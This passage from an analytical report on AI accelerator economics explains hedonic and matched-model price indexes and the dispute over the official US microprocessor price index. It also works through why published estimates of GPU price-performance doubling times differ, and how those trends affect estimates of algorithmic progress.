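- Take both prices from the same provider. At Vultr's prices, AMD's 42% advantage on Kimi K2.6 fell to 16%.
- Confirm that buyers can get the systems in the comparison, and look for newer rivals. IFP's 1.7-fold estimate assumed a Hopper network that Nvidia no longer appears to sell, and OpenAI left out Rubin.
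- Find out who paid for the test, who ran it and whether outsiders can repeat it. Signal65's raw tables allow others to recalculate its conclusions, while Jalapeño's results depend on access that OpenAI controls.

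## Quality-adjusted price indexes and official statistics

Benchmark comparisons rank chips on one workload at a time. Economists instead combine a product's features into one measure of quality and estimate how much the price of constant quality has fallen. That price is the inverse of price-performance. Statistical agencies use such estimates to split a rise in computer spending into higher prices and more computing.

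### Matched-model and hedonic indexes

A matched-model index averages price changes between two periods for products sold in both. It needs no measure of quality because it compares each product only with itself. But it captures technical progress only if sellers cut the prices of old products when better ones arrive.

A hedonic index uses a regression to estimate what buyers pay for each characteristic:

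ln(price) = a + b₁ × ln(characteristic 1) + b₂ × ln(characteristic 2) + … + d × D

D is 0 for prices from the first period and 1 for prices from the second. Each b is the percentage by which the price rises when that characteristic rises by 1%. d is the change in log price between the two periods that the characteristics do not explain, so the quality-adjusted price change is e^d − 1. For a longer series, analysts can run the regression on each pair of neighboring periods and multiply the values of e^d.

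Converting from logs back to dollars introduces a small bias. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *PPI Modifies Hedonic Quality Adjustment for Microprocessors* (2024) corrects for it with

price change = e^d × (τ₂ / τ₁) − 1

where τ is the average of e^(regression error) across the products in each period.

### Four accelerators, four answers

The example below uses prices given in earlier sections. The A100 price comes from a press report, and the others are Epoch AI's estimates. Performance is peak dense FP16 throughput.

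| Accelerator | TFLOP/s | Price in 2023 | Price in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | $10,000 | – |
| H100 | 989 | $30,000 | $26,000 |
| GB200 | 2,500 | – | $37,000 |
| GB300 | 2,500 | – | $43,000 |

Only the H100 has a price in both years, so the matched-model index falls by 13%. The geometric mean of price per TFLOP/s falls from $31.20 to $18.80, or 40%. Fitting the hedonic regression to all five prices gives

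ln(price) = 5.18 + 0.73 × ln(TFLOP/s) − 0.175 × D

and e^−0.175 is 0.84, a fall of 16%. The bias correction changes this by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

Price per FLOP/s falls faster than the regression-based index because it values twice the performance at twice the price. This is the same as fixing the regression's coefficient on performance at 1. In these data the coefficient is 0.73, so a chip with twice the performance sells for only 65% more, and the regression adjusts less for the Blackwell chips' speed.

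The H100's 2025 price also has a large effect. By then the chip was old and expensive for its performance, but the regression gives it the same weight as each new chip. Without that price, the calculation gives a 45% price drop. The two 2023 prices imply that a 2,500-TFLOP/s chip would have cost about $72,600 in 2023, while the GB200 and GB300 had a geometric mean price of $39,900 in 2025.

| Measure | Price change, 2023–2025 | Doubling time of quality per dollar |
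|---|---|---|
| Matched-model index | −13% | 9.7 years |
| Hedonic index, all prices | −16% | 7.9 years |
| Price per FLOP/s | −40% | 2.8 years |
| Hedonic index without the 2025 H100 price | −45% | 2.3 years |

Five prices are far too few for a reliable regression. The 95% confidence interval for the 16% fall runs from a fall of 76% to a near tripling of prices. Still, the example shows how much the estimate depends on whether older chips stay in the sample, which was also a central issue in the dispute over microprocessor prices.

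### Why the official microprocessor index stopped falling

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the US Producer Price Index (PPI), which tracks the prices domestic producers receive. Its index for microprocessors, the main processors in ordinary computers, fell by 48% a year from 2000 to 2004 but by only 6% a year from 2009 to 2013. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) argued that the slowdown came mostly from the index's method.

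The PPI used matched models, and Intel, the dominant producer, had changed how it priced old chips. Intel cut the list price of every desktop processor it introduced in 2000 and 2001 within a year of launch, but it did so for an average of only about 20% of those introduced from 2010 to 2012. New chips kept getting better, and their average launch price fell 11% a year from 2000 to 2013, but a matched-model index ignores the difference between a new chip and the one it replaces.

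*Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing* (Adams and Sawyer, 2024) gives the example of Intel's i3-2100, which sold for $120 from its launch in 2011 until Intel discontinued it in 2013. Its replacement, the i3-3210, was slightly faster, used less power and cost $117. A matched-model index would record no price change.

Byrne and colleagues estimated hedonic regressions on Intel's list prices for desktop processors. Their preferred version measured quality by a single benchmark score, from tests run under the rules of the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), and used only prices from each chip's first year on sale. They excluded later prices for two reasons. Intel may have offered growing discounts on older chips that its price list did not show. If it did not discount them, few customers would have kept buying the older chips, and an unweighted regression would give their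 prices too much influence.

The table shows the average price change per year in each period.

| Index | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official PPI | −48% | −26% | −6% |
| Hedonic, SPEC score, first-year prices | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| Hedonic, SPEC score, all prices | −40% | −42% | −27% |
| Hedonic, technical characteristics, first-year prices | −41% | −18% | −14% |

At 42% a year, the quality that a dollar buys doubles every 1.3 years. At 6%, it takes 11 years.

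The average price fall of 42% a year for 2009 to 2013 depends heavily on one year. The period terms in the preferred regressions are −0.438, −1.027, −0.450 and −0.251, which correspond to price falls of 35%, 64%, 36% and 22%. Together, these falls take an index of 100 in 2009 down to 11.5 in 2013. Without the 64% fall between 2010 and 2011, the average would be 32% a year.

The last row of the table uses characteristics such as clock speed, the number of cores (separate processors on one chip) and cache memory instead of the SPEC score. Clock speeds stopped rising after 2004 because of heat, and Intel improved performance in other ways. Byrne and colleagues argue that the characteristics missed much of this improvement and that a benchmark score is better because it measures what users get.

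In their regressions for 2006 to 2013, the coefficient on the SPEC score was between 2.1 and 2.9, so a chip that scored 10% higher typically sold for 22% to 31% more. When performance is rising, a hedonic index with a coefficient above 1 falls faster than price per unit of performance. In the accelerator example, the coefficient was below 1, so the full-sample index fell more slowly.

### The bureau's reply and its new method

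Economists at the bureau repeated the analysis in 2018 and found that the result depended on what the regression controlled for. The last column gives the share of price variation that each version of the regression explains.

| Controls for quality | Yearly price fall, 2009–2013 | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| SPEC score for one task at a time | 45% | 65% |
| SPEC score for many tasks at once | 30% | 84% |
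| Both scores and seven characteristics | 9% | 96% |

The one-task score, which Byrne and colleagues used, hardly reflects the number of cores. Three Intel chips with two, four and eight cores scored 73, 71 and 72 on it, although they cost $117, $339 and $999. Their many-task scores were 132, 183 and 328. Byrne and colleagues had reported very similar results with either score, but the bureau's economists did not find this. The economists also tried all 512 combinations of the nine controls. The estimated price decline averaged 14% a year and was steepest when the one-task score was the only control.

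Changes in the sample may also have affected the 42% figure. Byrne and colleagues had SPEC scores for only about half of Intel's desktop chips. The average launch price of those chips fell from $415 in 2005–2009 to $210 in 2010–2013, while the average for the rest fell only from $207 to $170. To test whether this mattered, they compared matched-model indexes for the two groups and found similar trends. But by their own argument, a matched-model index misses price changes that come from new chips, so the test could not rule out this kind of bias.

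The bureau's version with nine controls also has problems. In it, chips with higher single-task scores sell for less, other things equal, probably because the controls are too closely correlated for the regression to separate their effects. A regression that explains more of the variation in prices also does not necessarily estimate the period term better. For example, core counts and cache sizes could predict Intel's price tiers very well even if the regression missed other improvements within each tier.

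Performance at a fixed price provides a rough check on the 42% rate. Adams and Sawyer report that Intel chips priced from $200 to $299 had an average score on another benchmark, PassMark, of 3,484 in early 2009 and 11,221 in late 2019. That is a rise of 11.5% a year, equivalent to prices falling by about 10% a year. This comparison covers a longer period and gives every chip equal weight, but it suggests that the 42% rate did not last through the decade.

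Flamm's *Measuring Moore's Law* supports including technical characteristics because a small set of them explained 99% of the variation in benchmark performance across processors. Most of these also affect what a chip costs to make, which is a separate reason to include them. According to Byrne and colleagues, earlier estimates by Flamm also showed price declines slowing after 2004. Flamm also doubted the hidden-discount explanation, because the relationship between Intel's list prices and retail prices showed no break after 2006. Byrne and colleagues replied that retail prices cannot be used to infer what large computer makers pay.

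The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Integrated Microcircuits Indexes* (2018) describes the hedonic method the bureau adopted for desktop processors with its January 2018 data. The method compares neighboring quarters, uses chips up to 15 months old, and controls for the PassMark score and for characteristics chosen by how well they predict prices outside the sample. Applied to past data, it showed prices falling about 11% a year from 2009 to 2017. Under this method, the official microprocessor index would have fallen 39% between January 2009 and March 2015, when the bureau stopped publishing it, instead of the reported 31%. The old index therefore understated the decline, but by much less than Byrne and colleagues had estimated.

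### What official indexes cover now

The bureau extended the method to notebook processors in July 2018 and now also applies it to server processors. Its notices on these changes cover microprocessors but not GPUs or other accelerators.

FRED's *Producer Price Index by Industry* includes an official server index that covers mainframes, medium-scale systems, and Unix and PC servers. The index fell 13% a year from December 2004 to December 2012, but only 13% in total over the following 13 years. It fell by less than 1% between February 2023 and February 2025, when Nvidia's customers began moving from Hopper to Blackwell. Epoch AI's quarterly series grew 45% a year in nominal dollars from 2023 to 2025, equivalent to a 52% price fall over two years.

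Epoch AI's series covers only AI chips and uses their peak performance, while the official index covers many kinds of server, and its description does not mention accelerators. The official index stood at exactly 99.761 in every month from October 2025 to May 2026, and FRED gives no reason. SemiAnalysis reported that rising memory prices were making servers more expensive during those months, so the constant value is unlikely to reflect the whole market.

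The bureau has tested hedonic regressions for cloud computing but had not adopted them when it published the results in 2023. Its existing method assumed that when a new service replaced an old one, the price change equaled the average for similar services. The test used hourly prices from Amazon, Microsoft and Google for 2017 to 2019 and controlled for processors, memory, storage and operating system, but not for accelerators. Google changed neither its products nor its prices for almost two years, so the regression had no changes to measure for Google in that period. Amazon used to publish its own performance rating for each service but had stopped by 2021.

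The bureau's consumer, producer and import price programs all have to compare prices when a new product replaces an old one. Schneider's *Quality Adjustment Overview* lists the options. An agency can treat the two products as comparable, adjust for the difference in quality using production costs or a hedonic regression, or treat them as not comparable and estimate the missing price change from other products. If the prices of those other products are flat, the last option will show almost no change, however much better the new product is.

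The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *PPI Research* lists studies of microprocessors and cloud computing, but neither deals with accelerators. Outside government, Del Sozzo and colleagues, Epoch AI and Our World in Data all divide a performance figure by a price, and none estimates a hedonic index.

### Obstacles to a hedonic index for accelerators

The first obstacle is the small number of products. Adams and Sawyer simulated samples the size of Intel's desktop range in late 2017, about 90 chips per quarter. The bureau's method had a typical error of 1.1 percentage points when the true quarterly fall was 1.6%. A more detailed version, with separate terms for chips entering and leaving the market, did better only with more than about 500 observations. Accelerator datasets are far smaller. Epoch AI's quarterly series has 24 chips, and Del Sozzo and colleagues' study has prices for fewer than four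 GPUs a year on average.

With so few chips, an analyst can include only one or two characteristics, and the choice largely determines the result. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that FP16 performance doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years and release prices every five years. The table shows what these trends imply for different weights on speed and bandwidth, assuming that a chip with twice as much of everything is worth twice the price.

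| What buyers value | Yearly change in the price of constant quality |
|---|---|
| FP16 speed only | −29% |
| Speed and bandwidth equally | −19% |
| Bandwidth only | −7% |

A regression could in principle estimate how much weight a quality-adjusted price index should give to speed and bandwidth, but the two usually improve together from one hardware generation to the next, which makes their effects on price hard to separate. The right weights also differ between buyers, since bandwidth matters more for generating text than for training.

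Software can also change what a characteristic is worth. New software largely explains why the MI355X's peak throughput on one model more than doubled between Signal65's two tests. A regression on specifications would miss that gain, while one on benchmark results would include it and so measure progress in software as well as hardware.

Market power makes the results harder to interpret. *Why Are Semiconductor Price Indexes Falling So Fast?* raised the possibility that the steep declines of earlier decades partly reflected changes in Intel's profit margins instead of cheaper production. Changes in Nvidia's margins could likewise make prices fall faster or slower than production costs. As the B200 example showed, a small rise in margin can raise a chip's price substantially. A hedonic index would then show a higher price for the same quality, which is correct for buyers but misleading as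 a measure of technological progress.

When large customers move quickly to a new generation of chips, the old ones may have no meaningful price in the second period. A matched-model index then has no products to compare, and a hedonic index relies entirely on its estimate of what the extra performance is worth. In the accelerator example, removing the H100's 2025 price left only the A100 and the H100 for estimating that value.

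Most accelerators also lack list prices. Flamm (2017), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, warned that private data on semiconductor prices were getting worse, probably because the industry was consolidating. However, Epoch AI estimates sales of individual accelerators, whereas Byrne and colleagues had no sales figures for individual chips. An analyst could use these estimates to weight the regression by sales, so that an old chip that few people still buy would have little influence.

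### Effects on investment and productivity figures

Statisticians calculate real investment by dividing spending by a price index. Suppose companies spend $100 billion on AI hardware in 2023 and $200 billion in 2025. The table shows how much real investment would grow under different indexes.

| Price index | Price change over two years | Growth in real investment |
|---|---|---|
| Official server index (February to February) | −1% | 2.0-fold |
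| Hedonic index from the example, all prices | −16% | 2.4-fold |
| Epoch AI's series, in nominal dollars | −52% | 4.2-fold |

An error in real investment need not cause an equal error in real gross domestic product (GDP). Byrne and colleagues concluded that their index would hardly change real GDP growth, because most semiconductors go into other products and GDP does not count them separately. GDP does count AI servers, because companies buy them as investment goods, but it also subtracts imports. Any error in an imported server's real value cancels out if statisticians use the same price index for investment and imports, but part of the error remains if they use different indexes. For servers made domestically, an index that understates the fall in prices also understates real GDP growth.

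If a price index misses a fall in the quality-adjusted price of hardware, measured productivity growth will be too low for the companies that make the hardware and too high for those that buy it. The index understates both the makers' real output and the amount of computing the buyers have added. Economists estimate total factor productivity as the growth in output that labor and capital do not explain, so they would mistake the buyers' gains from having more computing for productivity growth.

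For example, suppose AI hardware earns 1% of an economy's income and the official index understates growth in the hardware stock by 30 percentage points a year. Capital's measured contribution to growth is then 0.3 percentage points a year too low. If output is measured correctly, estimated productivity growth among hardware users is too high by the same amount, which is a large error if the economy's total factor productivity grows by about 1% a year.

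## Why published doubling times disagree

The main studies of accelerator price-performance all divide speed by price, yet their doubling times range from 1.7 years to more than four. Most of the spread comes from the choices described in earlier sections. The published data allow rough estimates of each choice's effect.

### The main estimates

The slowest estimate still in common use is from Bergal's *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), published by AI Impacts. Epoch AI published a study of 470 GPUs in 2022, then *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), which covered chips that researchers had used in notable AI experiments. Its next figure came from Rahman's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (2024). Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) needed a hardware trend for *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, a study of AI and productivity, and Del Sozzo and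 colleagues describe how Baily's team got it. The two most recent estimates are the MIT study by Del Sozzo and colleagues and Epoch AI's quarterly series.

| Study | Chips and period | Performance | Price | Weighting | Yearly growth | Doubling time in years (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | GPUs, about 2006–2019 | FP32 | Purchase | Best value at each date | 17% | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | FP32 | Purchase | By model | 33% | 2.46 (2.24–2.72) |
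| Same, GPUs used in machine learning | 26 GPUs | FP32 | Purchase | By model | 40% | 2.07 (1.54–3.13) |
| Same, top GPUs | 57 GPUs | FP32 | Purchase | By model | 26% | 2.95 (2.54–3.52) |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 33 AI chips, 2010–2023 | FP32 | Release price, or cloud price less 40% | By model | 39% | 2.1 (1.6–2.9) |
| Rahman | Leading data-center GPUs | Not specified | One-eighth of a server, constant dollars | By model | 30% | 2.6 |
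| Baily and colleagues | Nvidia and AMD GPUs of all classes | FP32, no tensor cores | Database prices | By model | 32% | 2.5 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 68 Nvidia data-center GPUs, 2007–2025 | FP16, dense | Release, nominal | By model | 41% | 2.0 (1.9–2.2) |
| Same | Same | FP16, sparse | Same | By model | 50% | 1.7 |
| Same | Same | FP32, dense | Same | By model | 31% | 2.5 |
| Same | Same | FP32, sparse | Same | By model | 40% | 2.1 |
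| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 accelerators, 2023–2025 | TPP | Purchase, constant dollars | By spending | 49% | 1.7 (1.4–2.3) |

The 2022 intervals are at the 95% level and the others are at the 90% level. The MIT interval is an approximation calculated from the sample size and the share of the variation that the trend explains (90%).

Four of the twelve rows fall between 30% and 33% a year, or a doubling time of roughly 2.5 years. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the studies found different growth rates for both speed and prices. In Epoch AI's 2022 sample, FP32 speed doubled every 2.31 years and performance per dollar every 2.46, so prices rose only about 2% a year. In the MIT sample, FP32 speed grew faster, at 51% a year, partly because that figure includes tensor cores from 2020, but release prices also rose faster, at 15% a year, so performance per dollar grew at about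 the same rate.

Two of the figures in the table are doubtful. The AI Impacts page gives a tenfold fall in price over 17 years, which is a halving every 5.1 years. The widely quoted 4.4 years comes from Epoch AI's summary of earlier work. That summary gives 14.7 years for the same tenfold fall and may describe a different version of the page.

The second is the estimate by Baily and colleagues. Del Sozzo and colleagues report it as a 24% yearly fall in price per TFLOP/s. They also report the components as 23% yearly growth in speed and a 1% yearly fall in price, which combine to

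1.23 / 0.99 = 1.24

That is a 24% rise in performance per dollar, which is equivalent to a 20% fall in price and gives a doubling time of 3.2 years instead of 2.5. The 24% may therefore be a mislabeled growth rate, although separate averages do not always combine exactly.

Rounding can change a doubling time just as much. An Epoch AI newsletter reports that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year while their hardware costs doubled each year. Dividing 2.5 by 2 gives 25% annual growth in performance per dollar, or a doubling time of 3.1 years. The more precise trends used earlier give 2.4 years.

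### Which chips to include

Epoch AI's 2022 study shows how the choice of GPUs alone changes the doubling time, because it uses the same number format and kind of price for all three groups it compares. The doubling time is 2.07 years for GPUs used in machine learning and 2.95 years for those that offered the most FLOP/s per dollar in at least one month.

The faster trend among machine-learning GPUs may reflect changes in what buyers chose more than changes in the hardware. Epoch AI suggests that AI labs spent more over time on getting the best GPUs. If they moved from average products to unusually good ones, the trend among the GPUs they used would be steeper even if no type of GPU was improving faster than before. The sample is also small, and its interval easily includes the 2.46 years for all GPUs. Epoch AI therefore recommended 2.5 years and called anything below two or above three implausible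 given its data at the time, but its 2026 estimate is 1.7 years.

Studies define "top GPU" differently. Epoch AI's top GPUs are the best value for money, which often means gaming cards. Del Sozzo and colleagues choose the fastest data-center GPU of each year, regardless of price. These GPUs improved faster than data-center GPUs as a whole, but their prices also rose faster. Dividing their FP16 growth by their price growth gives 1.687/1.227 = 1.375, so their performance per dollar grew about 38% a year. That is a little slower than the 41% for all data-center GPUs.

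Errors in a dataset can also change the trend. The Median Group, a research organization, estimated a doubling time of 1.5 years, but Epoch AI found problems in the estimate, which the group has since corrected. Epoch AI then combined the group's data with a second dataset for its own study. It deleted the FP16 speeds of 20 GPUs because they were about 60 times lower than the same GPUs' FP32 speeds and looked like mistakes. The deleted speeds may have been correct, since Nvidia limited FP16 on some gaming cards to 1/64 of the FP32 speed. Deleting them was still reasonable, because nobody would choose to run those cards in FP16.

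### The gap between MIT and Epoch AI

Del Sozzo and colleagues compare their growth rates with Epoch AI's earlier ones:

| | Speed, MIT | Speed, Epoch AI | Per dollar, MIT | Per dollar, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16, dense | 62% | 36% | 41% | 30% |
| FP32, dense | 51% | 28% | 31% | 30% |

The MIT team gives two reasons why its doubling time differs from Epoch AI's. First, Epoch AI's dataset contains about 170 devices of many kinds, so rarely used products have a large influence on the trend, whereas the MIT dataset contains only Nvidia's data-center GPUs. Second, Epoch AI analyzes tensor cores separately from ordinary cores, while the MIT team combines them in one series.

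Tensor cores could account for most of the gap in speed without any difference in the sample. A sudden jump in the middle of a sample has a surprisingly large effect on a fitted trend, because it lifts all the later points and none of the earlier ones. If chips are spread evenly over time, the jump adds

6 × p × (1 − p) × ln(size of jump) / years in sample

to the logarithmic growth rate, where p is the share of the period that comes before the jump. The MIT team found that FP16 support and tensor cores together raised the speed of Nvidia's best GPUs roughly tenfold in 2016 and 2017, about halfway through an 18-year sample. That gives 6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 2.30 / 18 = 0.19, or 21% a year, more than the 14% from spreading the gain evenly.

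The MIT and Epoch AI growth rates for FP16 speed differ by a factor of 1.62/1.36 = 1.19, which a 21% effect would more than explain. The factor for FP32 is 1.18. Tensor cores reached 32-bit formats in 2020, and Epoch AI puts their advantage on the H100 at about sevenfold. A sevenfold jump in 2020 adds 14% a year, which is most of the FP32 difference. These calculations are rough because the tenfold figure describes each year's best GPU, not every GPU in the sample.

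The gap in performance per dollar is much smaller, and the two studies are harder to compare on that measure. According to Epoch AI, Rahman's 30% is based on leading data-center GPUs, each priced at an eighth of a DGX server. That sample is closer to the MIT team's than the 170 devices are, so the objection about rarely used products applies mainly to the speed figures. The MIT team also compares the same 30% with both its FP16 and its FP32 results in its table.

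Correcting for inflation makes the remaining gap slightly larger, because Del Sozzo and colleagues use nominal prices while Rahman already adjusts for it. If general prices rose 2.5% a year, the MIT rate for FP16 would be 44% in constant dollars. Rahman's adjustment uses a producer price index for the data industry instead of consumer prices. This could bias the result if the index falls when computing gets cheaper, because the adjustment would then remove some of the progress Rahman is trying to measure.

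Epoch AI has a good case for keeping tensor cores separate. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman reports 36% yearly growth in FP16 speed and describes tensor cores and new number formats as additional improvements. Forecasters can then decide whether to expect another such jump in the next decade, whereas extrapolating a combined series implicitly assumes one. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that their own growth rates will continue, because several of the gains came from methods that may soon have diminishing returns, such as shorter number formats and multiple dies.

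An advantage of Epoch AI's broader sample is that it includes Google's TPUs, which train some of the leading models. The MIT study excludes gaming cards, but it counts every GPU model equally, so a small inference card such as the A2 influences the trend as much as the H100. Its 102 GPUs include 14 from the Kepler generation and only seven from Hopper. The complaint that rarely used products get too much weight therefore applies to both studies.

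Combining figures for tensor cores and ordinary cores is easiest to justify when measuring how much faster AI hardware has become. Tensor cores gave developers a jump in speed that a series based on FP32 on ordinary cores leaves out. Epoch AI acknowledged in 2023 that FP32 figures are biased against chips designed for AI. In FP32, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a gaming card, offered the best price-performance of all, although Nvidia's RTX 4090 was about ten times as cost-effective in a 4-bit format.

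The prices used in the 2023 study may also have made its trend look slower. For TPUs and other chips that customers could only rent, Epoch AI took Google Cloud's prices on one day in July 2023 and subtracted an assumed 40% profit margin. Rents for older chips had probably fallen since their release, which would make those chips look like better value than they were when new and so reduce the measured improvement since then. The study also spread each purchase price over two years, but this doesn't affect the trend because it changes every price by the same factor.

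### Twelve quarters and one new generation

The period covered affects Epoch AI's 2026 estimate far more than tensor cores or shorter number formats do. The series contains only one major change of generation at Nvidia, from Hopper to Blackwell, and its growth rate depends on how much of the period falls before that change. The introduction of tensor cores cannot explain the fast growth, because AI accelerators already had them or similar units by 2023. Shorter number formats can explain little of it, because TPP largely cancels out their effect.

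Epoch AI publishes the score and spending for every group of chips each quarter, so anyone can refit the trend with different choices. Fitting the trend to the rounded figures gives the published 49%.

| Choice | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 49% | 1.7 years |
| Only the Nvidia chips listed by name | 48% | 1.8 years |
| H100 price fixed at $30,000 | 48% | 1.8 years |
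| GB300 scored in FP8 instead of FP4 | 40% | 2.0 years |
| Equal weight for each chip listed by name | 62% | 1.4 years |
| Series ends in the last quarter of 2024 | 19% | 4.0 years |
| Series starts in the first quarter of 2024 | 83% | 1.1 years |

An analyst who fitted the same series a year earlier would have found a doubling time of four years, close to the slowest estimate in the literature. Both shorter periods give growth rates well outside the published interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI calculated that interval by repeatedly resampling the 12 quarters, so it measures how closely a single trend fits those quarters but not how the result would change if the sample included more chip generations.

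Growth had slowed by the end of the series. Average performance per dollar rose 16% from the second quarter of 2025 to the third, but only 2% from the third to the fourth. By then, four-fifths of the spending was going to the GB200 and GB300, so further switching to Blackwell could add little to the average. If this pattern repeats, growth will stay low until Rubin takes a large share of spending and then jump again. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, gives the 49% as its main figure for chip performance per dollar and labels it the rate since 2023. Extending that rate for ten years assumes that a period with one unusually large transition is typical.

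Weighting by spending affects the result less than the choice of period does, but it changes what the result means. With equal weights, growth rises to 62% a year because two high-scoring chips, Amazon's Trainium2 and Google's TPU v6e, enter the list in 2024. They made up about 5% of spending in the last quarter of 2025, so they hardly affect the published series. Equal weights also make the result depend on how Epoch AI groups the chips, since the table combines most of the less common ones under "Other".

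The choice of number format for the GB300 affects the growth estimate more than all the non-Nvidia chips combined. Scoring the chip in FP8 instead of FP4 lowers estimated growth from 49% to 40%, which is close to the MIT rate for FP16.

By contrast, the disputed prices have little effect on the growth estimate. Leaving out Google's and Amazon's chips, to avoid mixing market and procurement prices, lowers growth by only a percentage point. The estimated decline in H100 prices contributes less than a point. Most H100 sales took place before Blackwell arrived, so the price cuts raised the middle of the series more than its end.

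### Five Nvidia chips, one change at a time

A small example with five Nvidia chips can compare all these choices on the same data. The V100 (2017) would be a useful sixth, but it has no comparable price.

| Chip | First shipped | Dense FP16 (TFLOP/s) | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | Q2 2016 | 19 | $5,700 |
| A100 | Q2 2020 | 312 | $12,000 |
| H100 | Q4 2022 | 989 | $30,000 |
| GB200 | Q4 2024 | 2,500 | $37,000 |
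| GB300 | Q2 2025 | 2,500 | $43,000 |

The A100's price is the one that its score in Epoch AI's series implies. The others are estimates from earlier sections. Performance per dollar rises from 3.3 billion FLOP/s for the P100 to 58 billion for the GB300. The trend comes from an ordinary regression,

ln(FLOP/s per dollar) = a + b × time in years

where the doubling time is ln 2 / b. For these chips b is 0.315, which corresponds to growth of 37% a year and a doubling time of 2.2 years. The next table changes one choice at a time.

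| Change | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 2.2 years |
| Sparse FP16 from the A100 onward | 47% | 1.8 years |
| FP8 for the H100, FP4 for the Blackwell chips | 67% | 1.4 years |
| TPP instead of FP16 | 41% | 2.0 years |
| FP32 on ordinary cores | 3% | 26 years |
| Constant dollars, with 3.3% inflation | 42% | 2.0 years |
| A100 priced as a share of its server ($25,000) | 40% | 2.1 years |
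| Blackwell chips priced as a share of their racks ($43,000 and $48,000) | 35% | 2.3 years |
| P100 left out | 21% | 3.7 years |
| First and last chips only | 37% | 2.2 years |

Using FP32 speeds on ordinary cores has the largest effect. Nvidia lists about 9.5 TFLOP/s for the P100, 19.5 for the A100, 67 for the H100 and 80 for the Blackwell chips, so speed rose roughly as fast as price. For these five chips, almost all the progress per dollar came from tensor cores and shorter formats. Relying on 32-bit speeds is therefore a weakness of Our World in Data's chart. From the H100 to the GB200, FP32 performance per dollar on ordinary cores fell about 3%, while dense FP16 performance per dollar doubled.

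That result is consistent with the FP32 doubling times of 2.1 to 2.5 years that Epoch AI found. Epoch AI's samples included gaming cards and earlier data-center GPUs, whose FP32 performance Nvidia and AMD were still improving quickly. Since then, Nvidia has used most of the extra space on its flagship chips for tensor cores.

Leaving out the P100 has the next-largest effect. Performance per dollar grew 67% a year from the P100 to the A100, a period that includes the introduction of tensor cores, but much more slowly afterward. An analyst who starts in 2020 gets a doubling time of 3.7 years from the same chips, prices and number format.

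Errors in price affect the doubling time much less, especially for chips near the middle of the period. More than doubling the A100's price shortens the doubling time by only about a tenth of a year. It shortens because the A100 comes before the midpoint of the sample, so lowering its price-performance makes the trend steeper. An error in the price of the first or last chip would matter more.

With only five chips, the 90% interval for the original trend is 22% to 54% growth a year, which corresponds to doubling times of 3.5 to 1.6 years. Nearly all the estimates in the first table lie within that range, so a few flagship chips cannot show which published trend is right.

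The data can be checked against Epoch AI's calculation that the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100. Epoch AI uses TPP and constant dollars. With the same choices, the five-chip data give

(60,000 / 43,000) / (304 / 5,700) × 1.033^9 = 35

TPP is 15,000 × 4 for the GB300 and 19 × 16 for the P100. The small difference from 37 is within the uncertainty of the GB300's price.

A 37-fold gain over nine years is 49% a year, which matches Epoch AI's rate for 2023 to 2025 only by coincidence. The nine-year rate compares two chips and includes the jump from tensor cores, while Epoch's rate follows average purchases over three years and includes the switch to Blackwell. Fitting all five chips with TPP and constant dollars gives a lower rate of 45% a year, or a doubling time of 1.9 years, because the regression also uses the three chips in between.

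### How the trend changes estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers also use hardware trends to estimate how fast algorithms are improving. *The Price of Progress* starts from the falling cost of reaching a given benchmark score. It focuses on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the hardware. A fall in price is then more likely to reflect technical progress. Among the open-weight models with the best combinations of price and score on GPQA Diamond, the cost of a given score fell 4.6-fold a year from April 2024 to late 2025.

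The study then removes the contribution of hardware and attributes what remains, about threefold a year, to better algorithms:

algorithmic progress = fall in cost / growth in hardware performance per dollar

The study cites Rahman's estimate for the hardware trend but treats it as a 30% yearly fall in the cost of a fixed level of performance, so it multiplies 4.6 by 0.70 and gets 3.2. Rahman's title refers to a 30% rise in performance per dollar, which would mean dividing by 1.30 and getting 3.5. A 30% fall in cost equals a 43% rise in performance per dollar, so the study removes more hardware progress than its source appears to support.

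Other hardware trends give a wider range of answers.

| Hardware trend | Yearly growth in performance per dollar | Remaining algorithmic progress per year |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth, Del Sozzo and colleagues | 8% | 4.3-fold |
| FP32, AI Impacts | 17% | 3.9-fold |
| Rahman, as a rise in performance per dollar | 30% | 3.5-fold |
| Rahman, as a fall in cost | 43% | 3.2-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | 49% | 3.1-fold |
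| Epoch AI, purchases in 2025 compared with 2024 | 91% | 2.4-fold |

Over three years, 2.4-fold yearly progress compounds to 14-fold and 4.3-fold progress to nearly 80-fold.

None of these trends is an ideal match. The 91% figure covers almost the same period as the benchmark prices but applies only to newly purchased chips. Companies that run open-weight models also use chips they bought or rented earlier, so their average hardware cost fell more slowly. The bandwidth trend suits text generation but leaves out gains from faster arithmetic and better connections between chips.

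Rental prices may be closer to what these companies pay. One-year H100 contract prices fell enough between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025 to raise performance per dollar by 25% a year. That rate gives 3.7-fold algorithmic progress, but it leaves out any gains from moving to newer chips.

Even with the right hardware trend, this method would count better chip utilization as algorithmic progress, because software that raises utilization lowers the cost of a benchmark score without changing the chip's peak speed. The benchmark data also add more uncertainty than the hardware trend does. The 90% interval for the original 4.6-fold fall runs from 2.2-fold to 9.6-fold, and dividing by any of the hardware trends leaves its relative width unchanged.
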